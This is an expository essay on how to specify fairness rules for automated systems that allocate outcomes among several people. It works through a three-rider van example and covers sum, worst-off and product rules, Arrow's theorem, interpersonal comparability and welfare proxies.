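# Specifying fairness rules for autonomous systems that allocate outcomes among several people

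## What a fairness rule for a machine has to settle

An allocation system is a machine that decides who gets what among several people, without a person approving each case. It may hand out something people want, such as a donated organ, or something they would rather avoid, such as delay. Its recipients are the people whose share it affects, whether or not they use the machine. When there is not enough to satisfy all of them, the system needs a fairness rule, the part of its specification that ranks outcomes when recipients' interests conflict. Such rules have long been studied in philosophy and in social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how to turn many people's interests into one collective ranking. They became an engineering problem when software began to make these choices in real time.

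Electricity grids are one example. On a sunny day, rooftop solar panels can produce more power than the local cables and transformers can carry, so the grid operator has to curtail some of them, or hold them below what they could generate. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at about 8 per cent of potential solar output in Texas in 2018 and in California in early 2020. The software has to choose whose panels to curtail, and *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) lists four aims that bear on the choice: to waste as little renewable power as possible, to give everyone access to the grid without discrimination, to share a public resource equitably, and to keep solar panels worth investing in. These aims can conflict, because the plan that wastes the least power may shut down one household's panels completely,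 although that household has the same right to the grid as its neighbours.

Organ transplantation is another example. *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* (2018), a guide from NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in Britain, explains that when a liver becomes available, a computer does a "matching run" and the best-matched patient gets the offer, wherever in the country they live.

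Control software routes fleets of driverless taxis over shared roads, usually to minimise total travel time. In *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that this objective does not constrain who is delayed. One fleet may slow every trip a little and another may slow a few trips badly, with the same average delay. They simulated fleets on the road networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, with demand taken from real taxi records. Whether short or long trips were affected most depended on the city and the software. After they adjusted for trip length, some districts still had consistently slower journeys than others, and the differences grew with traffic.

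Most software has an operator, and its objective usually describes what the operator wants. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned when it also takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They give the example of a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network while political polarisation rises. Better programming would not fix this, because the system already does what its operator asked.

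When a system serves one user, a better score can simply mean a better outcome for that user. When it serves several, the total can improve while one of them loses badly, so the designer has to specify in the objective whether that is acceptable. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, trained two traffic-light controllers on a simulated junction with eight lanes. One minimised the average wait, which came to 420.72 time steps. The other gave extra weight to the worst-served lanes, and it spread the waiting far more evenly with an average of 427.05. An engineer who looked only at the average would choose the first controller for a gain of 1.5 per cent and would not see how much less evenly it spread the waiting.

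Assistants built on language models have the same gap. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers train these models on conversations with a single user, so they learn no rule for arbitrating between several. Without one, a model may favour whoever words a request most assertively. The 26 models tested often failed to prioritise conflicting users consistently, even though the tests fixed the correct order of priority in advance.

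### One van, three riders

In a small example, a dispatch system divides one van's week among three people, Ana, Ben and Cal, by choosing one of four timetables. Each timetable gives each rider a level of welfare, which economists also call utility. This is a number from 0 to 100 for how well off that person is under the outcome. Where such numbers come from, and whether 10 points for Ana amount to the same as 10 points for Cal, are hard questions, but for now we assume that the numbers are sound and comparable.

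| Option | Ana | Ben | Cal | Sum | Product | Lowest | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 10 | **160** | 54,000 | 10 | 80 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 145 | **105,000** | 35 | 25 |
| 3 | 45 | 40 | 38 | 123 | 68,400 | **38** | 7 |
| 4 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 111 | 50,653 | 37 | **0** |

Option 3 gives all three riders more than option 4 does, so choosing between them needs no theory of fairness. Option 4 is Pareto-dominated, meaning that another available option is better for someone and worse for no one. Removing dominated options is a sensible first step, but it leaves options 1, 2 and 3, because switching from any one of them to another makes at least one rider worse off. Weng writes that Pareto efficiency "does not encode any notion of fairness".

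Three basic rules each select a different one of the remaining options. The sum rule, also called the utilitarian rule, selects the outcome with the highest total welfare, which is option 1, with 160. The worst-off rule, or maximin, selects the outcome whose worst-off recipient fares best, which is option 3, where Cal has 38. The product rule multiplies the recipients' gains over a fallback, the welfare each would have without the allocation, and selects the outcome with the highest product. Economists call this product Nash welfare, and engineers call the rule proportional fairness. If none of the riders has other transport, so that every fallback is zero, the product rule selects option 2, with a product of 105,000.

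The rules differ on which trades are good. Moving from option 1 to option 2 takes 30 points from Ana and 10 from Ben, and gives Cal 25. This is a net loss of 15 under the sum rule. The product rule uses proportions: Ana keeps two thirds of her welfare and Ben keeps five sixths, while Cal's grows to three and a half times its original level, so the product nearly doubles. Moving on to option 3 takes another 15 points from Ana and 10 from Ben to give Cal 3, which is an improvement only under the worst-off rule. There are serious arguments for and against each trade, and the arithmetic does not settle them.

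Engineers already use all three rules, often under other names. Hall and colleagues apply them to three households on one power line. Their first method minimises the total energy curtailed, which is the sum rule. Their second minimises the largest single curtailment, which is the worst-off rule. Their third maximises the sum of the logarithms of what each household may generate. This is the product rule with complete shutdown as the fallback, because adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the original numbers. It never cuts a household off entirely, since a single zero would make the whole product zero. The three methods give the households different amounts even though the cables and sunshine are the same.

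### Why a measure of inequality is not yet a fairness rule

None of these rules selects option 4, but a designer who tells the system to minimise inequality will get it, because its gap of zero is the smallest in the table. Under option 4, Ana gets 8 points fewer than under option 3, Ben gets 3 fewer, and Cal, whom an egalitarian would most want to protect, gets 1 fewer.

A more refined index does not help. The Gini index, the best-known measure of inequality, divides the average gap between pairs of people by twice the average welfare, so 0 means perfect equality. For the four van options it is 0.33, 0.11, 0.04 and 0, and minimising it again leads to option 4. Matt and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people and a choice between welfare levels of (2, 1) and (1, 1). The Gini index favours the second pair, although it leaves the first person a point worse off and the other no better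 off. They add that similar conflicts arise with the variance and the Jain index, a measure of evenness.

The fault in these indices is that they measure the gaps between people but not how well off everyone is. Weng sets out three principles for a function that ranks outcomes fairly. It should treat people in the same position alike, rank an outcome higher after a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one that does not reverse their order, and rank any outcome above those it Pareto-dominates. The Gini index satisfies the first two principles but violates the third because it measures only the gaps.

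The levelling-down objection to strict egalitarianism is that it can require choosing an equal outcome that is better for nobody. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, illustrate it with a choice between (1, 10) and (1, 1), where a strict egalitarian must choose (1, 1). An egalitarian can reply that equality has value in itself, so the equal outcome is better in one respect even if it is worse overall. This reply is coherent, but an egalitarian who gives it accepts that equality isn't the only consideration and needs a way to weigh it against the other.

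Chen and Xu (2026), in *Fairness as an Investment*, study this problem in virtual power plants, companies that pool the batteries of many households and sell their combined output to the grid. They consider a limit on the gap between the household a company calls on most and the one it calls on least. They point out that a company can meet this limit exactly by calling on nobody. In less extreme cases, the limit can shift business towards households the company would otherwise neglect, which in their model keeps those households engaged and makes more energy available later. It can also simply reduce the combined output, which in their model brings only losses. The gap is the same size in both cases, so its size does not show which effect the limit had. Chen and Xu propose loosening the limit wherever it would reduce the combined output.

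An index of inequality can still be part of a rule. Multiplying the average welfare in each van option by one minus its Gini index gives 35.6, 42.8, 39.4 and 37.0. Option 2 now comes first, and the wasteful option 4 falls behind option 3. The average corrects the ranking because it rewards higher welfare in itself.

### What happens when nobody states the rule

A specification without an explicit fairness rule still implies one, because any score that ranks the four timetables also ranks the outcomes for Ana, Ben and Cal, whether or not its author considered them. For example, "minimise total travel time" applies the sum rule to delay.

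The rule can also be built into the list of available actions. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, describe a power plant that must cut off some neighbourhoods when demand exceeds supply, and that can supply each neighbourhood either in full or not at all. If the modeller divides the area into fewer, larger neighbourhoods, some homes may lose power unnecessarily because the system cannot make a smaller cut. A seemingly technical decision about the size of the model therefore changes who loses power.

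Experiments show that language models can follow allocation rules that nobody stated. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models of the 2024 generation to divide goods among people who valued them differently. Unless the instructions asked for fairness, the models behaved as "stubborn welfare-maximizer agents", meaning that they leaned on the sum rule. For two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rule also depended on the form of the question. Both consistently favoured equal outcomes when they picked the fairest division from a menu, but rarely produced such outcomes when they had to devise the fairest division themselves.

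In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models allocate tasks among twelve smaller language models, with the number of tasks each received standing for its welfare. On a scale where 1 is perfect equality, random assignment scored 0.82 and the 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64. Shi and colleagues call the pattern utilitarian. The word describes the models' tendency better than their results, because a simple procedure that always favoured the most productive workers earned a return of 122 on the study's scale and no model exceeded 70. Most of the models therefore produced considerable inequality without the efficiency that might have justified it. Limits on answer length made the allocations more unequal, and threats or temptations in the instructions made them more equal. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently.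 The study remains relevant because systems with no stated rule still applied one, and incidental features of the prompt could change it.

Critics can dispute the terms of a stated rule, by contrast. *HCRide* (2025), a design for ride-hailing dispatch, defines fairness to passengers by waiting time. People who request a car in the same district and hour should wait about equally long, but a district's expected wait may rise as drivers become scarce there. Someone in a badly served district can object that this second clause excuses the longer waits that need correcting. Passengers of a fleet that only minimises total waiting may have the same grievance, but no stated fairness rule to challenge.

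### Allocation and prediction are different problems

Much of the research on "algorithmic fairness" is about prediction rather than allocation, and in particular whether a model treats groups such as men and women alike. The best-known test, statistical or demographic parity, requires that members of each group have the same chance of a favourable prediction. Kuppler and colleagues illustrate the difference with an employment agency, which first predicts who will still be out of work in six months and then uses those estimates to allocate places on a training course. Most of the moral choice lies in the allocation. If women do face a higher risk of long unemployment, a model forced to satisfy parity hides a need that the allocation rule might be meant to address. Kuppler and colleagues conclude that passing the parity test is in general neither necessary nor sufficient for a just allocation.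 Enforcing parity can also level down, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that it has come to create avoidable harm for everyone involved. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, add that such tests reduce welfare to whether a person is selected and require someone to name the protected groups beforehand. In the van example, if Ana and Cal formed one group and Ben the other, the group averages under option 1 would be 50 and 60, which would hide the gap between Ana's 90 and Cal's 10. Prediction tests and allocation rules can agree when capacity is short. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, treat each group as a single recipient and prove that a standard prediction test (equal chances for the people in each group who truly qualify) then coincides with the worst-off rule if, among other conditions,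 equal proportions of each group qualify.

### The decisions in order

Before they choose any formula, Chen and Hooker write down the task, the people it affects, the goals and the constraints. Whoever specifies a fairness rule then has these decisions to make:

1. Who counts, and what do the numbers measure? The van also affects people who never ride in it, such as whoever lives beside its parking place. Welfare might mean hours, trips or the riders' own reports. The specifier must also say whether a point for Ana equals a point for Cal, since Hall and colleagues show that the answer narrows the choice of formula.
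2. Which formula turns separate levels of welfare into one ranking? The sum, worst-off and product rules are the basic candidates, and there are others between them.
3. What do people have a claim to, apart from their welfare? If the operator promised Cal the van on Tuesdays, nothing in the table records it. Nor does the table show whether Ben would rather have Ana's hours than his own.
4. May one criterion carry the whole decision, as expected benefit did in the British liver scheme? If not, the specifier has to combine several. A minimum of 30 points for everyone, followed by the highest sum, would select option 2.
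5. How does the rule treat time and chance? Ten points for Cal this week look different if he comes first next week. A coin toss can give two riders equal prospects of a Saturday that only one of them will get.
6. Whose idea of fairness does the machine follow? Ana has reason to favour the sum rule and Cal the worst-off rule, and the company that owns the van may want neither.
7. What must the rule pass before it goes into use, and what will the operator measure afterwards? Hall and colleagues ask designers to state the rule, its parameters and the comparisons between people that it assumes as part of the specification, which gives a tester something definite to check.

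## Deciding who counts, what to measure and how people's gains compare

The van table depends on three decisions that nobody has yet defended. It includes only the riders, uses a single number for how well off each rider is, and counts a point for Ana the same as a point for Cal. Changing any of these decisions can change which timetable the same rule selects.

### The list of recipients

Chen and Hooker's list of the people a decision affects includes those it affects only indirectly. For a bank that automates its mortgage decisions, the list might contain the applicants, the bank, its stockholders and the community. To keep the example simple, they then consider only the applicants. A specification for a real system can also leave people out, without anyone noticing.

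Suppose that under option 1 the van leaves at five in the morning and wakes the neighbour who lives beside its parking place. Without the neighbour, the total for option 1 is 15 points higher than for option 2. If the noise makes the neighbour worse off by more than 15 points, option 2 has the higher total once the designer counts the neighbour, so it becomes the choice under the sum rule.

The other two rules need more care with bystanders. If one person's welfare is 5 under every timetable, for reasons unconnected with the van, and everyone else's is higher, the worst-off rule ranks all timetables equally unless it goes on to compare the next-worst-off person. Under the product rule, a neighbour who would sleep soundly if there were no van can only lose, so there is no gain to multiply. The designer can instead measure everyone's gains from some worst case, such as a van that leaves at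 five every day, but then the size of the neighbour's gain depends on how bad a case the designer chose.

Future users are the easiest people to leave out, because they can't yet make requests to the system. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) discusses irrigation when groundwater reservoirs are running low, and its worked example divides a fixed volume of water among the farmers who hold rights to it. The calculation leaves out whoever will farm the same land in thirty years. A designer can add a recipient to represent later users, or limit the total volume before the formula divides it. The limit is simpler, but it settles the conflict between present and future farmers outside the fairness rule, where fewer people will think to question it.

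A recipient can also be a group. Power companies deal with households, and Hall and colleagues allow a formula to weight each household by the number of people in it. If Cal also books for two children whose welfare matches Cal's own, Cal's number counts three times. The sums become 180 for option 1, 215 for option 2 and 199 for option 3, so option 2 ranks first. This weighting assumes that everyone in a household fares equally well. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) adds up individuals' benefits instead.

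### What the numbers measure

The economist Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, observed that moral philosophers who favour equality disagree about what should be equal. He considered a disabled person who gets half as much welfare as someone else from any given income. The same problem arises when two people share 100 hours of vehicle time. Suppose the first person's welfare is ten times the square root of their hours. The second person uses a wheelchair and loses part of every booking to a slow ramp, so their welfare is only five times the square root of their hours.

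The sum rule gives the first person 80 hours and the wheelchair user 20, with welfare of about 89 and 22. The wheelchair user both gets fewer hours and benefits less from each. Sen grants that the sum rule will not always do this, since a disabled person may gain more than others from an extra unit, but he argues that nothing in the rule prevents this outcome. Equal hours give welfare of about 71 and 35. Equal welfare, about 45 each, requires 20 hours for the first person and 80 for the wheelchair user.

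Giving everyone equal hours resembles the approach of the philosopher John Rawls, who compared people by their "primary goods", such as rights, income and opportunities. On that measure the slow ramp is irrelevant. Rawls had reason to avoid measuring welfare, because a system that equalises welfare has to give more to people who are hard to please. Sen describes them as needing champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and a beer. Sen proposes comparing people by their basic capabilities, meaning whether they can do things such as move about, eat properly and take part in community life. On this view, a wheelchair user who needs more hours to reach a doctor has a claim to them, but a rider who is miserable without weekends at the coast does not.

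Engineers face the same choice. Hall and colleagues simulated a server that sends video to three viewers over a wireless channel. The server controls the power of each signal, but the viewers care about frame rate. The product rule gave each signal equal power, as long as no viewer already had the full frame rate. The worst-off rule divided power to equalize frame rates, however inefficient that was. The sum rule gave all the power to the signals of the viewers who could use it most efficiently, and none to the others. The first two results would both fit a specification that called for "equal shares", one because power is equal and the other because frame rates are.

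Even a precise definition of benefit can leave a choice about how to calculate it. Heidari and colleagues measure a person's benefit from an automated decision by comparing what the person receives with what they deserve, and they accept either the difference or the ratio. Suppose one employee deserves 20,000 and receives 25,000, while another deserves 100,000 and receives 110,000. The second employee benefits more if we use the difference, but the first benefits more if we use the ratio.

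Some systems distribute chances of harm or benefit. When a driverless vehicle moves away from a lorry and towards a cyclist, it shifts risk from its passenger to the cyclist, although on most days nobody will be hurt. The number assigned to each person then has to reflect the possible outcomes for that person and how likely each one is, rather than what actually happens.

### Arrow's theorem

Once the designer has decided whom to count and what to measure, they still have to combine the measurements into one ranking of the options. The least demanding approach would use only each person's ranking of the options. Ana and Ben both prefer option 1 to option 2 and option 2 to option 3, so a majority vote would select option 1 even if it left Cal with nothing. Majority voting can also fail to produce a ranking. If Ana ranked three timetables x, y, z, Ben ranked them y, z, x and Cal ranked them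 z, x, y, majorities would prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in their modern form. With at least three options, no procedure for combining people's rankings satisfies all of the following:

- It can handle any combination of individual rankings.
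- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, it ranks x above y. This is the Pareto condition.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Its ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow deliberately left out the strength of people's preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. That restriction suits an election better than an allocation system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports Sen's argument that a planner who judges how good outcomes are, rather than counting votes, may need more information, such as measures of welfare that can be compared between people.

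Sen extended Arrow's framework in 1970 by replacing each person's ranking with numbers. He found that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if each person's scale can't be related to anyone else's, but that allowing some comparison between people removes it. Later work by Roberts, and by d'Aspremont and Gevers, established which rules each kind of comparison permits.

### Four kinds of comparison and the rules they permit

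Hall et al. and Shilov et al. present these results for engineers. They keep the Pareto condition and independence, and add continuity, which means that a tiny change in someone's welfare cannot change the ranking abruptly. Together, these conditions imply that the ranking depends only on how well off each person is under each outcome, a position called welfarism. To select a formula, the designer then asks which changes to the welfare numbers would preserve the information they carry. The choice should stay the same under any such change, just as a sound conclusion about temperature holds in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

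If the designer can tell who is worse off than whom, but not by how much, replacing everyone's number with its square root keeps all the usable information, so it must not affect the choice. If the rule must also treat people alike whatever their names (anonymity), it has to rank outcomes by a single position in the line from worst off to best off. That position could be the middle or the top, and in the van example both would select option 1. The worst-off rule, maximin, follows only with an added equity condition, a milder form of Weng's transfer principle, which says that a transfer of that kind never makes things worse. This condition provides most of the moral justification for maximin, but the shorthand "comparing levels gives maximin" omits it. Maximin also ignores the size of gains and losses. Sen points out that it prefers welfare levels of (3, 2) to (10, 1) just as it prefers them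 to (4, 1).

Next, suppose that each person's numbers are meaningful on their own scale but nothing connects the scales. Cal gains about eight times as much from moving from option 1 to option 2 as from moving from option 2 to option 3, but neither gain can be compared with anyone else's. The designer could multiply each person's numbers by a different positive constant, and shift them by a different amount, without losing information. Sen's impossibility applies here. The only rules that satisfy the Pareto condition, independence and continuity make one person a dictator, and anonymity excludes those too. The designer can avoid this result by weakening independence to Partial Independence, which lets the ranking of two outcomes also depend on one fixed benchmark, the fallback. This leads to the product rule, with each gain raised to a power, and anonymity makes the powers equal. Shilov and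 colleagues add that the product rule follows without weakening independence if everyone's scale has a natural zero, only the units are arbitrary, and all welfare is positive.

A common unit makes gains and losses comparable between people, although each person's zero point may be arbitrary. The Pareto condition, independence and continuity then give a weighted sum. Adding anonymity makes the weights equal, which gives the plain sum rule.

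With full comparability, both levels and differences have the same meaning for everyone. The same three conditions now permit any rule of the form

W = m + g(u₁ − m, …, uₙ − m),

where u₁ to uₙ are the welfare levels, m is their mean and g is an adjustment for inequality. The adjustment must double when every distance from the mean doubles, and it must never make a gain to someone count against an outcome. One such rule gives a weight γ to the worst-off person's welfare and the remaining 1 − γ to the mean. For the van it selects option 1 if γ is below 0.17, option 2 between 0.17 and 0.71, and option 3 above that. The richest information therefore leaves the designer with the widest choice.

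The next table shows which timetable each rule selects when the designer changes the van's numbers.

| Change to the numbers | Sum rule | Worst-off rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Multiply Cal's numbers by ten | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Add 50 to Cal's numbers and to Cal's fallback | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Take the square root of everyone's numbers | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Raise Ana's fallback from 0 to 50 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

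Multiplying Cal's numbers by ten turns them into 100, 350, 380 and 370. The sum rule now selects option 3, which totals 465 against 460 for option 2, because Cal's small extra gain now outweighs what Ana and Ben lose. The worst-off rule now selects option 1, because Cal is no longer the worst off under any timetable and Ben's 60 is the highest minimum. Every product grows tenfold, so the product rule ranks the options as before. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) reports the same contrast for a measure of how much a group loses when its members act selfishly. Rescaling one player's utility changed the measure when it was based on the sum but not when it was based on the product.

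The kind of comparison also limits what an operator may say about the results. In the original table, the total for option 1 is 10 per cent above the total for option 2. After Cal's scores are shifted by 50 points, it is only 8 per cent above, although nothing about the riders has changed. Shilov and colleagues show that with a common unit, only ratios of differences are meaningful. An operator may say that moving from option 3 to option 1 adds 1.7 times as much welfare as moving from option 3 to option 2, because the shift does not change that ratio.

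### Where a common unit could come from

The sum rule needs an exchange rate between people, but a rough one may be enough. If one of Cal's points is worth k of Ana's or Ben's, the sum rule selects option 1 when k is below 1.6, option 2 when k is between 1.6 and about 8.3, and option 3 when k is higher. A designer who is confident that k lies between 1 and 1.5 therefore knows that the rule selects option 1, without knowing k exactly. Korinek and Balwit take a similar view of social goals in general. They hold that a complete ranking is unattainable but that a system can follow a partial one.

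This weakens the argument that a designer who does not know the exchange rate should use the product rule. A rate may exist even if the designer is unsure of it. Someone who treats the scales as wholly separate will select option 2 even if every plausible value of k favours option 1. The argument is stronger when the operator has no defensible range for k, or no authority to judge whose losses matter more.

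Social choice theorists have often assumed a common unit without saying what would justify it. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, repeat this criticism and propose a test. Something can serve as a common unit if adding an amount t of it to any outcome raises everybody's utility by t. Money passes if an extra pound adds one unit to each person's utility, whatever they already have. The unit can also be more abstract, such as a proportional increase in everything a person consumes. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies on such a unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must add up people's utilities.

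They do not claim that equal numbers stand for equal happiness, which limits what the proof can settle. If the unit is an hour of van time, an hour counts as one for Ana, who goes shopping, and one for Cal, who goes to dialysis, by definition. More than one unit can pass the test. For people with consistent preferences over risky prospects, Caradonna and Raines show that the ordinary sum, the sum of utilities rescaled to a common range, and the product rule are all sums in different units. Whoever picks the unit therefore makes much of the moral choice.

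Rescaling everyone to a common range can let an option that nobody would choose change the result, so it isn't a neutral way to avoid this. If each rider's worst timetable scores 0 and their best scores 1, then with the four original timetables option 1 totals 2.00 and option 2 totals 1.89. Suppose a fifth timetable is added that gives Ana 10, Ben 37 and Cal 30. All three riders prefer option 3 to the new timetable, but it widens Ana's range from 53 points to 80, so each of her points counts for less and option 2 now wins by 2.08 to 2.00. A company that wanted option 2 could get it by adding such a timetable. Hall and colleagues use a similar example, in which two outcomes are tied until someone changes the costs of a third, to explain why independence matters.

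Normalisation is easy to overlook. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a way to average the priorities that different stakeholders would apply to heart transplants. It first scales each person's list of weights to the same geometric length, and notes that each list could instead be scaled to add up to one. The two methods can produce different averages. If one stakeholder puts all the weight on a first criterion and another divides it evenly between two, the first method gives the first criterion 2.4 times the weight of the second criterion, while the second method gives it three times the weight.

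The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gerry Mackie's objection that independence excludes information that is relevant in any ordinary sense. In the American presidential election of 2000, for example, it would prevent the ranking of Gore and Bush from depending on what voters thought of Nader, who was also on the ballot. Hall and colleagues accept that a designer may relax the condition if they deliberately name the reference points the ranking may depend on, whereas in the rescaled van example, whoever wrote the menu set those points by accident.

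### Choosing the fallback

The product rule needs no exchange rate between people, but its result depends on the fallback. Suppose Ana owns a car and would have a welfare of 50 without the van. Her gains are 40 under option 1 and 10 under option 2, and options 3 and 4 drop out because they leave her worse off than her car does. The product is 24,000 for option 1 and 17,500 for option 2, so the rule switches to option 1, the timetable Ana likes best. This makes sense as a prediction of what the three would agree to, since Ana can walk away, but much less as a way to serve those who need the van, because having a car gets Ana a better timetable.

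Shilov and colleagues consider whether a minute of delay means the same to everyone, using an example with 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters. It might, since everyone has 24 hours in a day. But the long-distance commuters may have accepted a long journey in return for a larger house, so the two groups' delays may not be comparable. If they aren't, Shilov and colleagues measure each commuter's gain relative to the delay they would suffer if nobody controlled the traffic. This protects people from ending up worse off than they are now, but it also takes the present distribution of delay as the starting point.

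The irrigation example also takes existing entitlements as given, but in a different way. Shilov and colleagues use each farmer's water rights as the exponent in the product, with no water as the fallback. The formula then gives a farmer with half the rights half the water, whatever the crop is worth. Many places already divide water this way. The mathematics shows which assumptions lead to that division, but not that the original distribution of rights was fair.

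Matt and colleagues prefer a rule with two reference points, taken from the economists Kalai and Smorodinsky. It measures what fraction of the way each person has moved from their fallback towards the best they could have had alone, and selects the outcome that makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. Like the product rule, it works with separate scales. For the van, with fallbacks of zero, it selects option 2, which gives Ana 67 per cent of her best result, Ben 83 and Cal 92. Matt and colleagues favour it because the product rule can give a household less after a grid improvement meant to help it, which would discourage investment.

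They also show that four existing methods of curtailing solar power are this same rule with different reference points. For example, two households might share a line that can carry 6 kilowatts of exports. Household A could generate 10 kilowatts and uses 2, while household B could generate 8 and uses 4.

| Fallback | Best case | What the households get equally | A may generate | B may generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
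| No generation | Full generation | Share of potential output | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Own use | Full generation | Share of potential exports | 6 | 6 |
| Own use | Own use plus a fixed export allowance | Kilowatts exported | 5 | 7 |
| Full generation minus a fixed cut | Full generation | Kilowatts lost | 7 | 5 |

Which household may generate more depends on the reference points chosen. If the fallback is generating enough for its own use, each household has a right to that electricity and only the rest is divided. If the fallback is no generation, the electricity for home use is divided too.

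Matt and colleagues simulated these methods on a model of a neighbourhood grid in Walenstadt, Switzerland. When applied to exports, both the sum rule and the product rule cut some households much more than others at midday, depending on their electrical distance from the substation. If kilowatts really are not comparable between households, this inequality is not evidence of unequal welfare, though neighbours who compare their meters may find that hard to accept.

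### From true welfare to a proxy

Hall and colleagues return to their three households on one power line and write the specification in four steps. They first define a household's loss as θ(p − x), where p is what its panels could generate, x is what the operator allows, and θ is how much each lost unit matters to that household. Second, they ask what the operator knows about θ. If all the rooftop systems are identical and face the same tariff, one value may work for every household. Losses then have a common unit, and the sum rule applies. If the values differ and the operator cannot verify them, each household's losses are on a separate scale, and the product rule applies. If the operator can tell only which household is worst affected, the worst-off rule applies, and with equal values of θ it minimises the largest cut.

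The third step is to fix the parameters. No household has a claim to priority, so the weights are equal, and the fallback remains complete shutdown. The fourth step is to compute the result and report it. The report might state, for example, that the operator treats the households' scales as separate because households differ in ways it cannot observe.

Writing the steps down makes a doubtful assumption easier to find. To say that the household with the largest cut is the worst affected, the operator must assume that θ is the same for everyone. But an operator who knows this has a common unit for comparing households and could equally well have used the sum rule. The operator would then be choosing the worst-off rule because of its priorities, and could not defend that choice by citing a lack of information.

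An operator rarely observes welfare itself and has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Hall and colleagues call a proxy consistent when every rule permitted by the chosen kind of comparison ranks outcomes by the proxy exactly as it would rank them by true welfare. The condition differs from rule to rule:

- For the worst-off rule, it is enough that the proxy is the same increasing function of welfare for everybody.
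- For the sum rule, the proxy must be welfare multiplied by one common constant, plus an amount that may differ between people. If the possible outcomes are varied enough, nothing looser will do.
- With full comparability, the added amount must be the same for everybody too.
- For the product rule, each person's gain over the fallback, as the proxy measures it, must equal λ × (true gain)^α. The constant λ may differ between people, but the power α may not.

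The last condition explains why taking square roots did not affect the product rule's choice for the van, because it set α to one half for everybody. A proxy that changes only one person's scale nonlinearly can change the choice. If the system recorded the cube root of Cal's welfare but left Ana's and Ben's as they were, the products would be about 11,600 for option 1 and 9,800 for option 2. The rule would then select option 1, the timetable that is worst for Cal, because the proxy understates Cal's large loss.

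In the solar example, exported power meets the condition. A household first uses its own electricity to replace expensive purchases, then for less urgent purposes, and sells what remains. The operator cannot know what the domestic uses are worth, but once the household is exporting, each further kilowatt earns money at a steady rate. With zero exports as the fallback, the household's gain is therefore proportional to the power it exports. The product rule still works if households value that income at different rates, but the sum rule does not. The operator can therefore apply the product rule using only meter readings, as long as cuts never reduce the power a household uses itself.

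When a proxy fails the test, Hall and colleagues advise the designer to assume less comparability, change the rule or its fallback, or find a better proxy. If the designer asks people directly instead, they may misreport their preferences when the answer affects their share. Even a plausible proxy can fail in practice, as one did in the British liver scheme.

### People who have adapted to having little

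Even an accurate report of how satisfied people are can mislead, because people adjust to their circumstances. Sen returns to the disabled person and now supposes that they are content, perhaps because of a cheerful temperament, low expectations or religious faith. The sum rule still gives them little, since they get less out of extra resources than others do. A rule that favours the worst off doesn't help them, because by their own account they are not badly off, and neither does Rawls's approach, because they have the same goods as everyone else. Sen argues that if they should still have help to get about, the reason must lie in what they are able to do.

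The same can happen with the van. Suppose Cal has grown used to staying at home and reports a welfare of 60 under option 1, 65 under option 2 and 66 under option 3, instead of 10, 35 and 38. The sums are now 210, 175 and 151, the lowest numbers are 60, 50 and 40, and the products, with fallbacks of zero, are 324,000, 195,000 and 118,800. All three rules select option 1, the timetable that does least for Cal. Choosing a different formula would not help, because the problem is how welfare is measured.

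Sen would count happiness alongside objective facts, such as whether a person is hungry, cold or able to move about, and he objects only to counting it alone. His approach therefore still gives weight to Cal's contentment, which a defender of reported welfare can argue is real and that a designer should not overrule. A dispatch system could also record whether each rider can reach work, a doctor and the shops, and Cal's low expectations would not change those records.

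A capability index still requires a formula and a way to compare people. Sen notes that one can add up the index across people or give priority to whoever has least of it, just as with utility. Someone also has to decide how much each capability counts, and he accepts that these weights depend on the society. A designer in a devout town might count the journey to a place of worship as basic, while a designer elsewhere might leave it off the list. A rider whose week was the same in both towns would then get different scores.

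## Choosing a formula that aggregates welfare

A designer who has a sound welfare number for each of the three riders still needs a formula to turn those numbers into a ranking of timetables. Knowing which comparisons between people are meaningful rules out some formulas, but more formulas remain when more comparisons are meaningful. The choice among the remaining formulas depends on the reasons for preferring one trade-off between riders to another, and different reasons support each of the main formulas.

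### Harsanyi's case for the sum rule

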